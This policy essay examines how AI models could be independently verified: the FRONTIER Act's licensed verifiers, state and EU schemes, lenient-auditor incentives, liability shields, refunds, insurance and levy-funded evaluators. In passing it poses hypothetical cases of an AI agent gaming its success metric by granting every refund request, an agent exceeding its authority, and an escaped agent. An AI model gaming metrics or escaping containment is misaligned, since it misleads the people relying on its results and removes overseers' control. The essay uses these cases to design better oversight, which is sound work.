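Other terms are stronger, and much better than an evaluator usually gets by asking. The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer can't read a bad report and suppress it, as bond issuers could with ratings. The developer must provide unredacted records and access to staff, and the report must describe any important limits on what the IVO could examine.

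The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO is found to have misled the government about its methods, departed from them in a way that seriously weakened its work, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out not to have had acceptable safeguards. It has a defence in that case if it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer failed to make it.

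This defence gives IVOs a good reason to put problems in writing. But it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, because that is the safest report for them, and readers might then overlook the serious ones.

The bill creates few other risks for IVOs. After a catastrophe, victims can sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, not carelessness, and they need clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack couldn't sue the IVO even if its misconduct was wilful. The bill also sets no fine for an IVO that lies in a report, although developers that break the verification rules face fines of up to $1 million a day.

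A bad report wouldn't automatically stop a developer from selling its model. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is adequate. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules on when developers must fix problems, but doesn't itself penalise a developer whose safeguards the IVO finds inadequate. If the IVO thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for powers short of suspension that would let the government make companies close gaps earlier.

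### What buyers would see

A developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular IVO report within 30 days of receiving it. It could remove trade secrets and security details but would have to explain why. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who choose to take part, could ask the Under Secretary to compare the redactions with the full text. This would improve on METR's arrangement with Anthropic, in which METR can object to a redaction but nobody else can check it.

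If the IVO learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplementary report to the government and the developer within seven days. The duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so buyers could keep relying on the old finding until the next regular report, up to seven months later. Congress could fix this by requiring the developer to post a notice that the finding has lapsed, even if the reasons have to stay secret.

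A favourable report would give the developer no protection from lawsuits. The immunity belongs to the IVO alone.

### The bill's progress in Congress

The bill has not become law. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Democrats then won the House, and Keith expects Democrat Frank Pallone to take over the Energy and Commerce Committee in January (*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026).

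Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) summarise in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

The July text of the bill bars states from placing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. An outline of changes to the bill that Trahan released on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though the full text wasn't public by the end of the month. Even the July version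 lets states set rules for their own AI purchases, so a state could still demand an audit as a customer.

The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will then have to introduce it again. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supports the independent audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. At a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

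### California, Connecticut and the European Union

California considered a bill, SB 813, that would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. Fathom backed the bill. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, reports that it failed in this year's session but expects similar bills to return. California's main law on frontier models, SB 53 of 2025, offers no such protection. As passed, it requires large developers to publish how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire one.

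According to Weil, Connecticut has gone further than any other state. A law enacted in spring 2026 set up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). A certificate from an IVO would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

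The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to test their most capable models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders of their choice evaluate them too. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

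| Arrangement | Is it compulsory? | What can a buyer see? | Does a pass reduce the developer's liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Yes, for large developers | A summary and a redacted report | No |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Yes, for very large developers | A summary and redacted regular reports, but not supplementary ones | No, though the IVO gets immunity |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | No | That a company holds a certificate, if it says so | Yes, it was to give a shield |
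| California's SB 53 | No audit required | How the developer uses outside evaluators | No |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | That a company holds a certificate, if it says so | Partly |
| EU code | Only for developers that sign, with exceptions | At most a summary | No immunity, though regulators consider commitments under the code when they set fines |

In the EU, the evidence goes mainly to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Developers publish a summary of their risk assessment only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so a business customer may never find out what the outside evaluator concluded. In Connecticut, a certificate is useful in court even if no customer asks for it. That could keep evaluators in business where buyers ignore them, but it also means that certificates may have to convince judges rather than buyers.

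### The case for private verifiers

The idea behind these IVO schemes comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". As Weil describes it, the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers have to pay those regulators for oversight. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

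Laws that license private evaluators respond to a real weakness of government. Officials understand frontier models less well than their developers do, and a rule that names a particular test may be useless a year later. For example, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer measure the most capable models. A private body could hire specialists at market salaries and replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature.

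Supporters also expect competition to improve the methods. Fathom likes the FRONTIER Act because it sets one public standard, lets competing organisations work out how to test for it, and lets the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that each IVO would build a track record, and that no developer wants to work with one known for being slow or incompetent.

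The last claim is probably true, but a developer may be just as reluctant to hire an IVO that is fast, competent and strict. It is also hard to learn from results in the field, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose one IVO's methods miss twice as many dangerous flaws as another's. If five developers have a combined 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, the two IVOs' records will probably look the same for decades. The Under Secretary would have to compare them on near misses and flaws found later, and so would need reliable reports of both.

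The argument about expertise is stronger. Evaluators such as METR have found things that officials would probably have missed, without a licence or a legal right of access. Giving such evaluators access by law could be very valuable even if competition between them improved nothing.

### Lenient verifiers and liability shields

Weil, a law professor, thinks private verification has the same flaw that discredited the credit rating agencies. He expects developers that choose and pay their own independent verification organizations (IVOs) to favour lenient ones, so that competition lowers standards.

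The FRONTIER Act would worsen this problem in one way, by creating so few customers for evaluators. Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored the bill with Jay Obernolte, describes the companies it covers as a "handful" in a statement from Obernolte's office. If five developers needed an IVO and one firm served two of them, each would provide about half of the firm's profits. Under the reputation condition for evaluators, that firm would have a financial reason to report a flaw only if its chance of being caught hiding it were above 50%.

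A liability shield adds a second problem because, Weil argues, a developer then needs to do only what qualifies it for the shield. Without the shield, the developer would have a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the lawsuits it prevents.

Giving certified developers immunity can increase harm if the certificate doesn't require every worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a model causes $100 million a year in expected harm. One safeguard would prevent $40 million of it and another $30 million, and each costs $10 million. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would adopt both, leaving $30 million. If a certificate requires only the first safeguard and gives complete immunity, the developer drops the second. The remaining harm is then $60 million instead of $30 million, and the victims bear all of it.

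But victims often can't prove what caused their loss. If they recovered only a fifth of the harm, the first safeguard would save the developer $8 million in damages and the second $6 million, so the developer would adopt neither and the harm would stay at $100 million. A shield would then reduce the harm to $60 million, because the developer would spend $10 million on the first safeguard to escape $20 million in lawsuits.

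A shield can therefore help where the courts are weak and the verifier is strict. If the verifier is lenient enough to require neither safeguard, the harm stays at $100 million and the victims also lose the fifth they would have recovered. This is why Weil's two problems are worse together, and why SB 813 was riskier than the FRONTIER Act. The risk from Connecticut's partial protection falls between the two, because a certified company still faces some liability in court.

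### Can the government police the verifiers?

Supporters of IVOs know about the incentive to be lenient, and answer that the government will revoke the licence of any IVO that grades too easily. Weil replies that this brings back the original difficulty, because a public body can catch a lax verifier only if it is expert enough to question the verifier's technical judgements and independent enough to resist powerful companies. If the government could build such a body, much of the reason for private verification would disappear.

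This goes a little too far, because checking a sample of someone's work, as the colleges in Gujarat did, takes fewer people than doing all of it. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. Oddly, the bill doesn't require a different IVO to conduct it.

Suppose the Under Secretary orders such a check on one report in five, and a check exposes half of the lax reports. An IVO that gives one false pass then has a 10% chance of being caught, far below the 50% needed for the firm with two clients. If it has to give a false pass every six months to keep the client, its chance of being caught at least once rises above 50% after seven reports, or three and a half years. Spot checks therefore work better against repeated false passes than against a single one for a developer in a hurry.

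Weil's argument is stronger for the judgements that matter most, such as whether a model's benefits outweigh a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. Repeating a test won't settle that question, so a regulator would have to decide whether the first independent verification organization (IVO) was lenient or just mistaken, which does take the expertise that the government was assumed to lack.

Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence. If there are only two or three IVOs, revoking one's licence could leave several of the largest developers without a verifier. The bill makes revocation compulsory once the Under Secretary finds a serious failure, but this may only make officials slower to find one. Fines, a temporary ban on new clients or a public reprimand would be easier to use. Weil would replace IVOs with liability insurers, which lose their own money if they misjudge a developer.

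### Assigned auditors, accreditation and direct review

A simpler change is to let the regulator choose the IVO. Assigning auditors was part of the reform that made pollution reports in Gujarat more accurate. Congress could add this to the FRONTIER Act without redesigning it. The Under Secretary would assign a licensed IVO to each very large developer for, say, three years, and collect the fee from the developer. The bill already requires large developers to pay the government a registration fee.

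If officials assigned independent verification organisations (IVOs) to developers, a developer could no longer dismiss an IVO for being too strict, although with only two or three IVOs the assignment would hardly be random and officials could play favourites. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, quoted by Keith, says the state's legislators are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. They also want to avoid expanding the government, but assignment would need at least a small public office.

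Another option is to let developers keep choosing their auditors but inspect those auditors more closely. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and others at least every three years. The companies still choose and pay their auditors. The board's inspectors, who don't work for rival firms, replaced the peer review that accountants had long relied on and that SOC 2 auditors still use.

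Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* uses financial auditing as its closest model for AI. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, argues there that paid evaluators will always look biased, so accreditors should make sure they all follow the same rules. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first, because clients can't tell which evaluators can do the work. Accreditation would help ordinary buyers more than the FRONTIER Act would, since a hospital could look for an accredited firm to test its AI scribe.

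Accreditation works less well without settled standards. A PCAOB inspector can compare an audit with detailed accounting and auditing rules, but Rumman Chowdhury, whose company builds AI evaluations, told Fathom that she has to help every client define what "good" means. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. An accreditor could still check basics such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it described, kept its records and disclosed who paid it. Those checks alone might have caught the audit firms in the Delve case, if the allegations are true.

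Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed that the government review models directly. A public reviewer doesn't risk losing clients, and it can use classified information about weapons that a private firm may never see. But it would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and it would answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons to pass or fail a model. A single reviewer could also become a bottleneck. CAISI could do part of this job, for instance by repeating some of the IVOs' tests. The Foundation for American Innovation favours IVOs but also wants the government to have its own strong measurement capability.

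### When there are too few evaluators

All these arrangements need qualified people, who are scarce, so the largest developers might hire them all and leave smaller companies waiting. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem for start-ups because a developer needs no outside auditor until it has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, and a company of that size can also afford the audit.

Companies just above the threshold could still face delays. Suppose there are five very large developers and three large ones. The five very large developers need ten IVO reports a year in total, plus one audit each, because the duties of the lower tiers also apply to them. The other three need one audit each, bringing the total to 18 reports and audits. If evaluators can complete only 15 a year and serve their biggest customers first, the three smaller companies get no audits. Letting the same firm combine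 an audit with an IVO report would free up some capacity, but the developer would lose the independent view of a second firm.

The deadlines could make this worse. Very large developers must hire an IVO within a year after the first IVO with room for a client is licensed. If that IVO could take only two clients and no other was licensed by the deadline, three of the five developers would be breaking the law through no fault of their own. Once the law has been in force for a year, a company that newly qualifies as large has 90 days to find an auditor. The bill has no exception for a developer that looks for an auditor and can't find one.

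The EU's code makes an exception for developers that search for an outside evaluator and don't find one, but a developer can search badly. The code suggests a public call that stays open for 20 business days, which is a reasonable test of effort but doesn't cover the pay or access on offer. A developer that offered four days with the finished model would get fewer serious applicants than one that offered four months inside the company. A better exception would let the regulator grant extra time after seeing the terms the developer had offered, and would require the developer to tell its customers that no outsider had yet examined the model.

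## Delayed payment, warranties, insurance and pooled funding

Even when the law requires a developer to hire an evaluator, the developer keeps its customers' money if the evaluator's favourable report turns out to be wrong. Contracts can instead let buyers withhold or recover payment when the product fails, which gives the seller a reason to supply a good product even without an evaluator. Another kind of reform leaves the terms of sale unchanged but has someone other than the developer pay the evaluator, so the evaluator has less reason to please the developer. Insurance can partly improve both the seller's and the evaluator's incentives.

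### Testing before paying

A buyer's simplest protection is to try the product on its own work before paying. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a market where buyers can do this at a cost in *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry*. A seller lists several models, each with a price and a claimed quality. After a buyer orders one, the seller decides which model to deliver, and the buyer decides whether to test it on its own data before paying. In equilibrium, the seller delivers either the model the buyer ordered or the worst one on the list.

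The earlier scribe figures show how cheap and accurate the test has to be. A good scribe is worth $100,000 to the hospital and costs the vendor $70,000, a bad one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000, and the price is $82,000. Suppose the hospital's test costs $3,000 and accepts 90% of good scribes and 20% of bad ones. As when hospitals pay a certifier for tests, the hospital tests some of the time and the vendor cheats some of the time. By the paper's formulas, the hospital tests 99% of the time and the vendor delivers a bad scribe 14% of the time. If the test cost $10,000, the vendor would cheat a third of the time, and the hospital would lose an average of $2,000 if it ordered a scribe. Li and colleagues find that cheaper or more accurate checks help sellers as well as buyers, because buyers who trust the check will pay more.

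This test is barely accurate enough to deter cheating. If it accepted 21% of bad scribes instead of 20%, cheating would be profitable even if the hospital tested every time.

A test is also useless if the buyer would pay regardless of the result. In an example from Li and colleagues, a cheap model is worth 11 to the buyer and costs 9, while an excellent one is worth 1,000 and costs 10. A buyer who ordered the excellent model and received the cheap one would still accept it, because it is worth more than the price of 10. The seller knows this and would always send the cheap model. The buyer therefore orders the cheap model and gains 2 instead of 990, even though testing costs almost nothing. A contract that cut the price sharply after a failed test would usually solve the problem, because it would give the buyer a reason to test.

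AI services are harder to test than a product delivered once, because the vendor keeps delivering them throughout the contract. A vendor could use its best model during a two-week trial and send requests to a cheaper one afterwards. The buyer can guard against this by keeping some trial questions secret and rerunning them at random times during the contract.

### Paying in stages and by results

Paying in stages limits how much a bad vendor earns before the buyer leaves. If the hospital pays its $82,000 in monthly instalments, a vendor with a bad scribe makes a profit of about $4,300 a month, while a good vendor makes $12,000 over the whole year. The bad vendor therefore makes less than the good one if the hospital notices and leaves after two months ($8,700), but more if it takes three ($13,000). Staged payment also depends on the hospital being able to leave, which high switching costs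 can prevent.

With escrow, a third party holds the money until the work is done. Some AI agents already work on these terms. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which the client's payment goes into an account controlled by software. If the job succeeds, the software pays the agent's provider, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. If the job fails or runs out of time, the client gets the money back. On this description, the evaluator is paid only when a job succeeds, which gives it a reason to approve bad work. A flat fee for either verdict would be better.

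Escrow protects only the client's fee, which is enough when an agent writes a report. But an agent that trades currency handles the client's own money before anyone can check the result. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng et al., 2026) proposes adding an underwriter for such jobs. The underwriter charges the client a premium and promises to cover specified losses up to a limit. It may also require the agent's provider to post collateral, which the provider forfeits if the agent fails in certain ways.

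A buyer can also pay only for successful results. Suppose the retailer from the earlier example pays $1 for each customer email its agent resolves. A good agent costs the seller 50 cents per email and resolves 80% of emails, so the seller makes an average of 30 cents per email handled. A bad one costs 20 cents per email and resolves 15%, so the seller loses an average of 5 cents.

This works only if the retailer can recognise a resolved email. If it treats an email as resolved whenever the customer doesn't write back, an agent that grants every refund request will look excellent. A bad agent that "resolved" 60% of emails this way would earn its seller 40 cents per email, more than the good one, and the retailer would also lose the money it refunded. An outside evaluator could check a random sample of the emails that the seller wants to be paid for.

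### When a refund separates good sellers from bad

A refund works differently from a test because a seller that offers one is betting on its own product. Let *R* be the refund, and suppose good and bad products lead to refunds at different rates. Only good sellers will offer the refund if

price − good seller's cost − (good product's refund rate × *R*) > 0

price − bad seller's cost − (bad product's refund rate × *R*) < 0

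Rearranging gives the range of refunds that works:

(price − bad seller's cost) / bad product's refund rate < *R* < (price − good seller's cost) / good product's refund rate

Suppose 5% of contracts for good scribes and 80% of contracts for bad ones end in a refund. At a price of $82,000, the refund must be more than $65,000 ($52,000 / 0.8) for bad vendors to lose money by offering it, and less than $240,000 ($12,000 / 0.05) for good vendors to make a profit. A full refund of $82,000 is in that range. A good vendor that offers it makes $7,900 per contract on average, and a bad one loses $13,600. The hospital can then treat the offer as evidence of quality without reading any test reports. A refund larger than the price could also work, but it would tempt the hospital to invent complaints.

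A suitable refund exists only if bad products lead to refunds often enough compared with good ones. At these prices and costs, the bad scribe's refund rate must be at least 4.3 times the good one's ($52,000 / $12,000).

Hidden defects often fail this condition. Suppose customers discover a security flaw in 2% of contracts for bad scribes, and 1% of contracts for good scribes end in a refund because customers blame the vendor for somebody else's mistake. The refund would have to exceed $2.6 million to deter bad vendors and stay below $1.2 million to keep good ones, so no refund works. If customers never discover the flaw, the bad vendor never pays and can safely promise any amount. Refunds are therefore most useful for everyday errors, which buyers can already learn about for themselves.

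A refund also fails if the seller can't pay it. AI makes this more likely because one flaw in a model can affect every customer at once. Suppose a vendor with contracts at 1,000 hospitals has spent most of its income and has $20 million left when all the hospitals ask for refunds. Each gets $20,000 instead of $82,000. If this happens 80% of the time with a bad scribe, the bad vendor still makes $36,000 per contract on average. Performance bonds deal with this problem in construction. A contractor buys one from a financial company, which pays the customer if the contractor doesn't finish the job.

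Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) write in *AI Governance through Markets* that AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. An indemnity is a promise to cover a customer's losses, often from lawsuits, so it can help pay for harm to other people that a refund would not cover. But even an unlimited indemnity is worth no more than the seller's assets, so buyers need to know who would pay if the seller went bankrupt. This is usually an insurer.

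### Why an insurer might evaluate honestly

Weil, who criticises verifiers chosen by developers, would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance because insurers have a financial reason to judge them accurately. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. It would either assess the developer or hire an independent evaluator to do so. It could also monitor the developer during the policy and refuse to renew unless the developer fixed its problems. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to judge any model. The developer would get no legal immunity.

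Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, with support from fire insurers that had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, and Weil thinks this still works because a toaster mostly endangers the people who buy it, so they want a mark they can trust. Much of the risk from frontier AI, however, falls on people who don't buy it, and their wishes don't affect sales.

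The German inspection bodies known as TÜV have a similar origin. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. These examples make Weil's idea plausible, but they are cases in which the arrangement lasted, so we can't infer from them how often insurers' inspections failed.

Having money at stake may also discipline an insurer only slowly. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim, so fair cover costs $10 million a year. A careless insurer puts the chance at 0.2% and charges $2 million. It wins the client and has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a claim, so its managers may have collected their bonuses and retired before anyone discovers the mistake.

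Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects compulsory insurance to fail if the law is badly designed, even though Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would probably gain from it. In a new market, competing insurers may underprice cover to win customers and collect data on losses. Large developers may also use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, so nobody outside the company has any money at stake.

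Trout prefers a narrow rule for the few leading developers. Each would need cover of perhaps $2 billion or more for named catastrophes from an insurer with a high rating for financial strength, and captives wouldn't count. The result would probably be a single specialised insurer. The model is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and sets premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

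Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, a company owned by its customers. Mutuals have the best record of preventing losses, according to Trout, partly because members who pay for each other's accidents have a reason to watch each other. But a mutual of AI developers would have to resist pressure to inspect leniently, because the companies it inspected would own it. It would work best if one member's carelessness cost the others more than strict inspections did.

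Insurance also depends on liability law to influence developers' behaviour. An insurer pays what the developer owes, so if courts hold developers responsible for very little, even a perfectly priced policy will hardly change what they do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report about frontier models, makes this point against the idea that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of their risks. However, Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that stricter liability could leave potential victims worse off if the gain in safety is smaller than the rise in what they pay to insure against injury.

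### What AI policies cover today

The policies now on sale are much smaller than the ones Weil and Trout want. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and its policy for model errors pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers quoted in the article put the largest developers' possible liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

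Smaller firms have more choice. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy for businesses that use AI agents. The policy covers a business's own losses and claims by others when, for example, an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe answers. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, cover starts in January 2027 and may include misdirected payments and runaway usage charges. The retailer with the refund agent might find such a policy more useful than a certificate, because it would pay for at least some of the agent's mistakes.

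Ordinary business insurance is becoming less reliable for AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes new standard clauses that let insurers exclude injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. A shop whose policy had such a clause might have no cover if its chatbot told a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Many insurers that have the option to exclude AI may not use it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, says it will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs does.

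Specialised AI insurance policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose. If the vendor replaces that model with a newer one, the customer may lose cover without knowing. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which on a strict reading would exclude every large language model.

Insurers often run simulated tests before they sell an AI policy, which Hindustan Times calls a de facto audit. How thorough the tests are depends on how much the insurer could lose. If a $50 million policy has a 2% chance of paying out in full each year, the insurer expects $1 million in claims a year. It won't spend another $1 million on an AAL-2 audit, the moderate grade of assurance, to improve that estimate. Much larger policies could justify more thorough testing. Insurers told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million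 dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year, compared with at most 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, so the insurer could easily afford a few audits. But Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse anything much above $500 million unless the government steps in.

### Sparse data and losses nobody can pay

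Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and few such records exist for AI. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are sceptical of relying on insurers for AI safety, citing the trouble cyber insurers have had telling careful companies from careless ones. If AI insurers have the same trouble, careful developers will pay the same premiums as careless ones and get no reward for their care.

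Weil replies that insurers have never waited for complete data. They covered satellites before there was a history of satellite losses, and under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 they formed pools to insure nuclear reactors with no history of meltdowns. They need only a price at which they are willing to provide coverage, and they can charge more when there is little evidence. A developer could then lower its premium by giving evaluators more access.

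This last effect would be valuable because developers now have reasons to keep access narrow, but it depends on insurers understanding evaluators' findings. Trout concedes that premiums may depend mostly on crude measures such as a company's size and its customers' sector. Such premiums would discourage developers from expanding too fast but would do little to reward better safeguards. Insurers could still make cover conditional on particular protections, as cyber insurers do when they require multi-factor authentication.

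Trout finds that insurers did fairly well with risks they had thought about but couldn't measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents. They did badly with the September 11 attacks and pandemic business closures because hardly anyone had imagined such losses. Frontier AI probably poses both kinds of risk.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which AI agents handled clients' money, with an average failure rate of 15%. An underwriter that knew every agent's true failure rate and charged exactly the expected loss (the fair premium) cut clients' losses by 61%, but ended $1,412 in debt. A fair premium only breaks even on average, so bad luck can ruin an insurer that adds no margin. With a 60% margin, the underwriter finished $9,431 ahead. But doubling the fair premium reduced the share of clients who bought cover from 45% to 13%.

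In an example with invented failure rates, an underwriter that failed to recognise any risk charged nothing for cover, so 82% of clients took it, and the underwriter lost $67,483. Clients would have been happy with the cover until the underwriter stopped paying claims. The figures can't predict any real market, but they show that the number of companies buying AI insurance is a poor guide to whether insurers have judged the risk correctly.

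Weil accepts that private insurance can't cover the worst catastrophes. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any insurer could pay. Insurance also falls short for much smaller losses. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its insurer has $5 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can lose only its $5 billion, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. A premium based on that loss would reflect 0.5% of the expected harm. Weil writes that for risks this large, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

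He answers that insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and that the government would keep monitoring the risks that premiums don't reflect. Developers could share the cost of any disaster that one of them caused, as nuclear plant operators in the United States do. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses, set high enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. He also argues that measures that prevent ordinary losses, such as better containment of models during tests, make catastrophes less likely too.

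The last answer is the most practical but covers only part of the problem. Better containment would help whether an escaped agent deletes a customer's files or attacks a power grid. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a pathogen might prevent few insurable losses, so an insurer would have little reason to demand it. Near-miss damages would help if the filter failed and somebody noticed in time.

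Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government insure these risks and charge developers a fee based on the danger. The fee would be set by surveying experts, including the developers, using a scoring method meant to reward honest answers. This would put a price on catastrophic risk without waiting for a catastrophe, but developers would help set their own fees, and only a disaster could show whether the experts were right.

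### Other ways to pay evaluators

Brundage and colleagues list several groups that could fund evaluators, including insurers, pools run by regulators, business customers in high-stakes fields, and the whole industry through levies. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they find little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works and don't recommend one.

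| Who pays | Reason to want accurate reports | Who can benefit without paying | Whom the evaluator may want to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, through a levy | They share the damage to their reputation if one of them has an accident | Developers that stay out of a voluntary scheme | The industry as a whole |
| A regulator's pool | The public blames it for accidents | Few, if the fee is compulsory | Officials and politicians |
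| Donors | Their own aims | Everyone else | A small number of funders |
| Buyers | They have to use the product | Buyers who wait for others to pay | Customers, but not strangers who might be harmed |
| Insurers | They pay claims | Rival insurers | Insurers looking for reasons to refuse claims |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) sets out the most concrete plan for a levy. Each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, this comes to about $10 million to $50 million each, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators, so an evaluator that criticised one developer wouldn't lose its fee. Evaluators would rotate between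 companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

A central fund that companies pay into is a promising design because central payment was part of the reform that made pollution audits in Gujarat more accurate. It also raises far more than donors are likely to provide each year. Five companies paying $30 million each could fund up to 150 audits at $1 million apiece, although there aren't enough evaluators to do that many.

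The plan's weakness is that it starts out voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring its founding members together and provide the first money. Suppose every dollar in the fund brings the industry $2 worth of public trust, shared equally among five developers. If all five pay $20 million, each has a net gain of $20 million. But each company's own $20 million payment returns only $8 million to that company, so each would rather let the other four pay. A government could solve this by making the levy compulsory, or by buying models only from companies that contribute.

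Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a levy, because a company that rents computing power could pay far less than one that builds its own data centres to get the same amount. A levy on all AI development spending, including rented computing power, would be harder to avoid.

The fund would also have to prevent its contributors from controlling it. No single developer could punish an evaluator, but developers might all prefer mild standards and could press for them when the fund decided which evaluators and methods to approve. Koivula and Tlaie would give civil society a say in running the fund, which would help if its representatives could outvote the companies or at least publish their objections.

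A regulator can charge mandatory fees and both assign and pay evaluators. Evaluators would then depend on the regulator's budget, and officials could punish a strict evaluator by giving it less work the following year, though fixed terms would make this harder.

Donations let evaluators work without industry or government money, and have allowed METR to work without charging developers. But donations can stop suddenly, and donors have no particular reason to fund the evaluations a hospital needs before it buys. A donor may care much more about catastrophes than about whether an AI scribe records the right drug.

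Buyers can gain by sharing the cost of an evaluation, but each would rather read a report that somebody else paid for. Suppose an evaluation of AI scribes costs $500,000, and the evaluator plans to publish the results for free. If only 20 of 100 hospitals contribute $20,000 each, the evaluator raises $400,000 and can't do the work. Hospitals could agree to pay only if at least 50 others signed up, or their association could include the cost in its membership fee. Restricting the report to hospitals that pay would also raise money, but then fewer hospitals would choose better scribes, and vendors would have less reason to improve.

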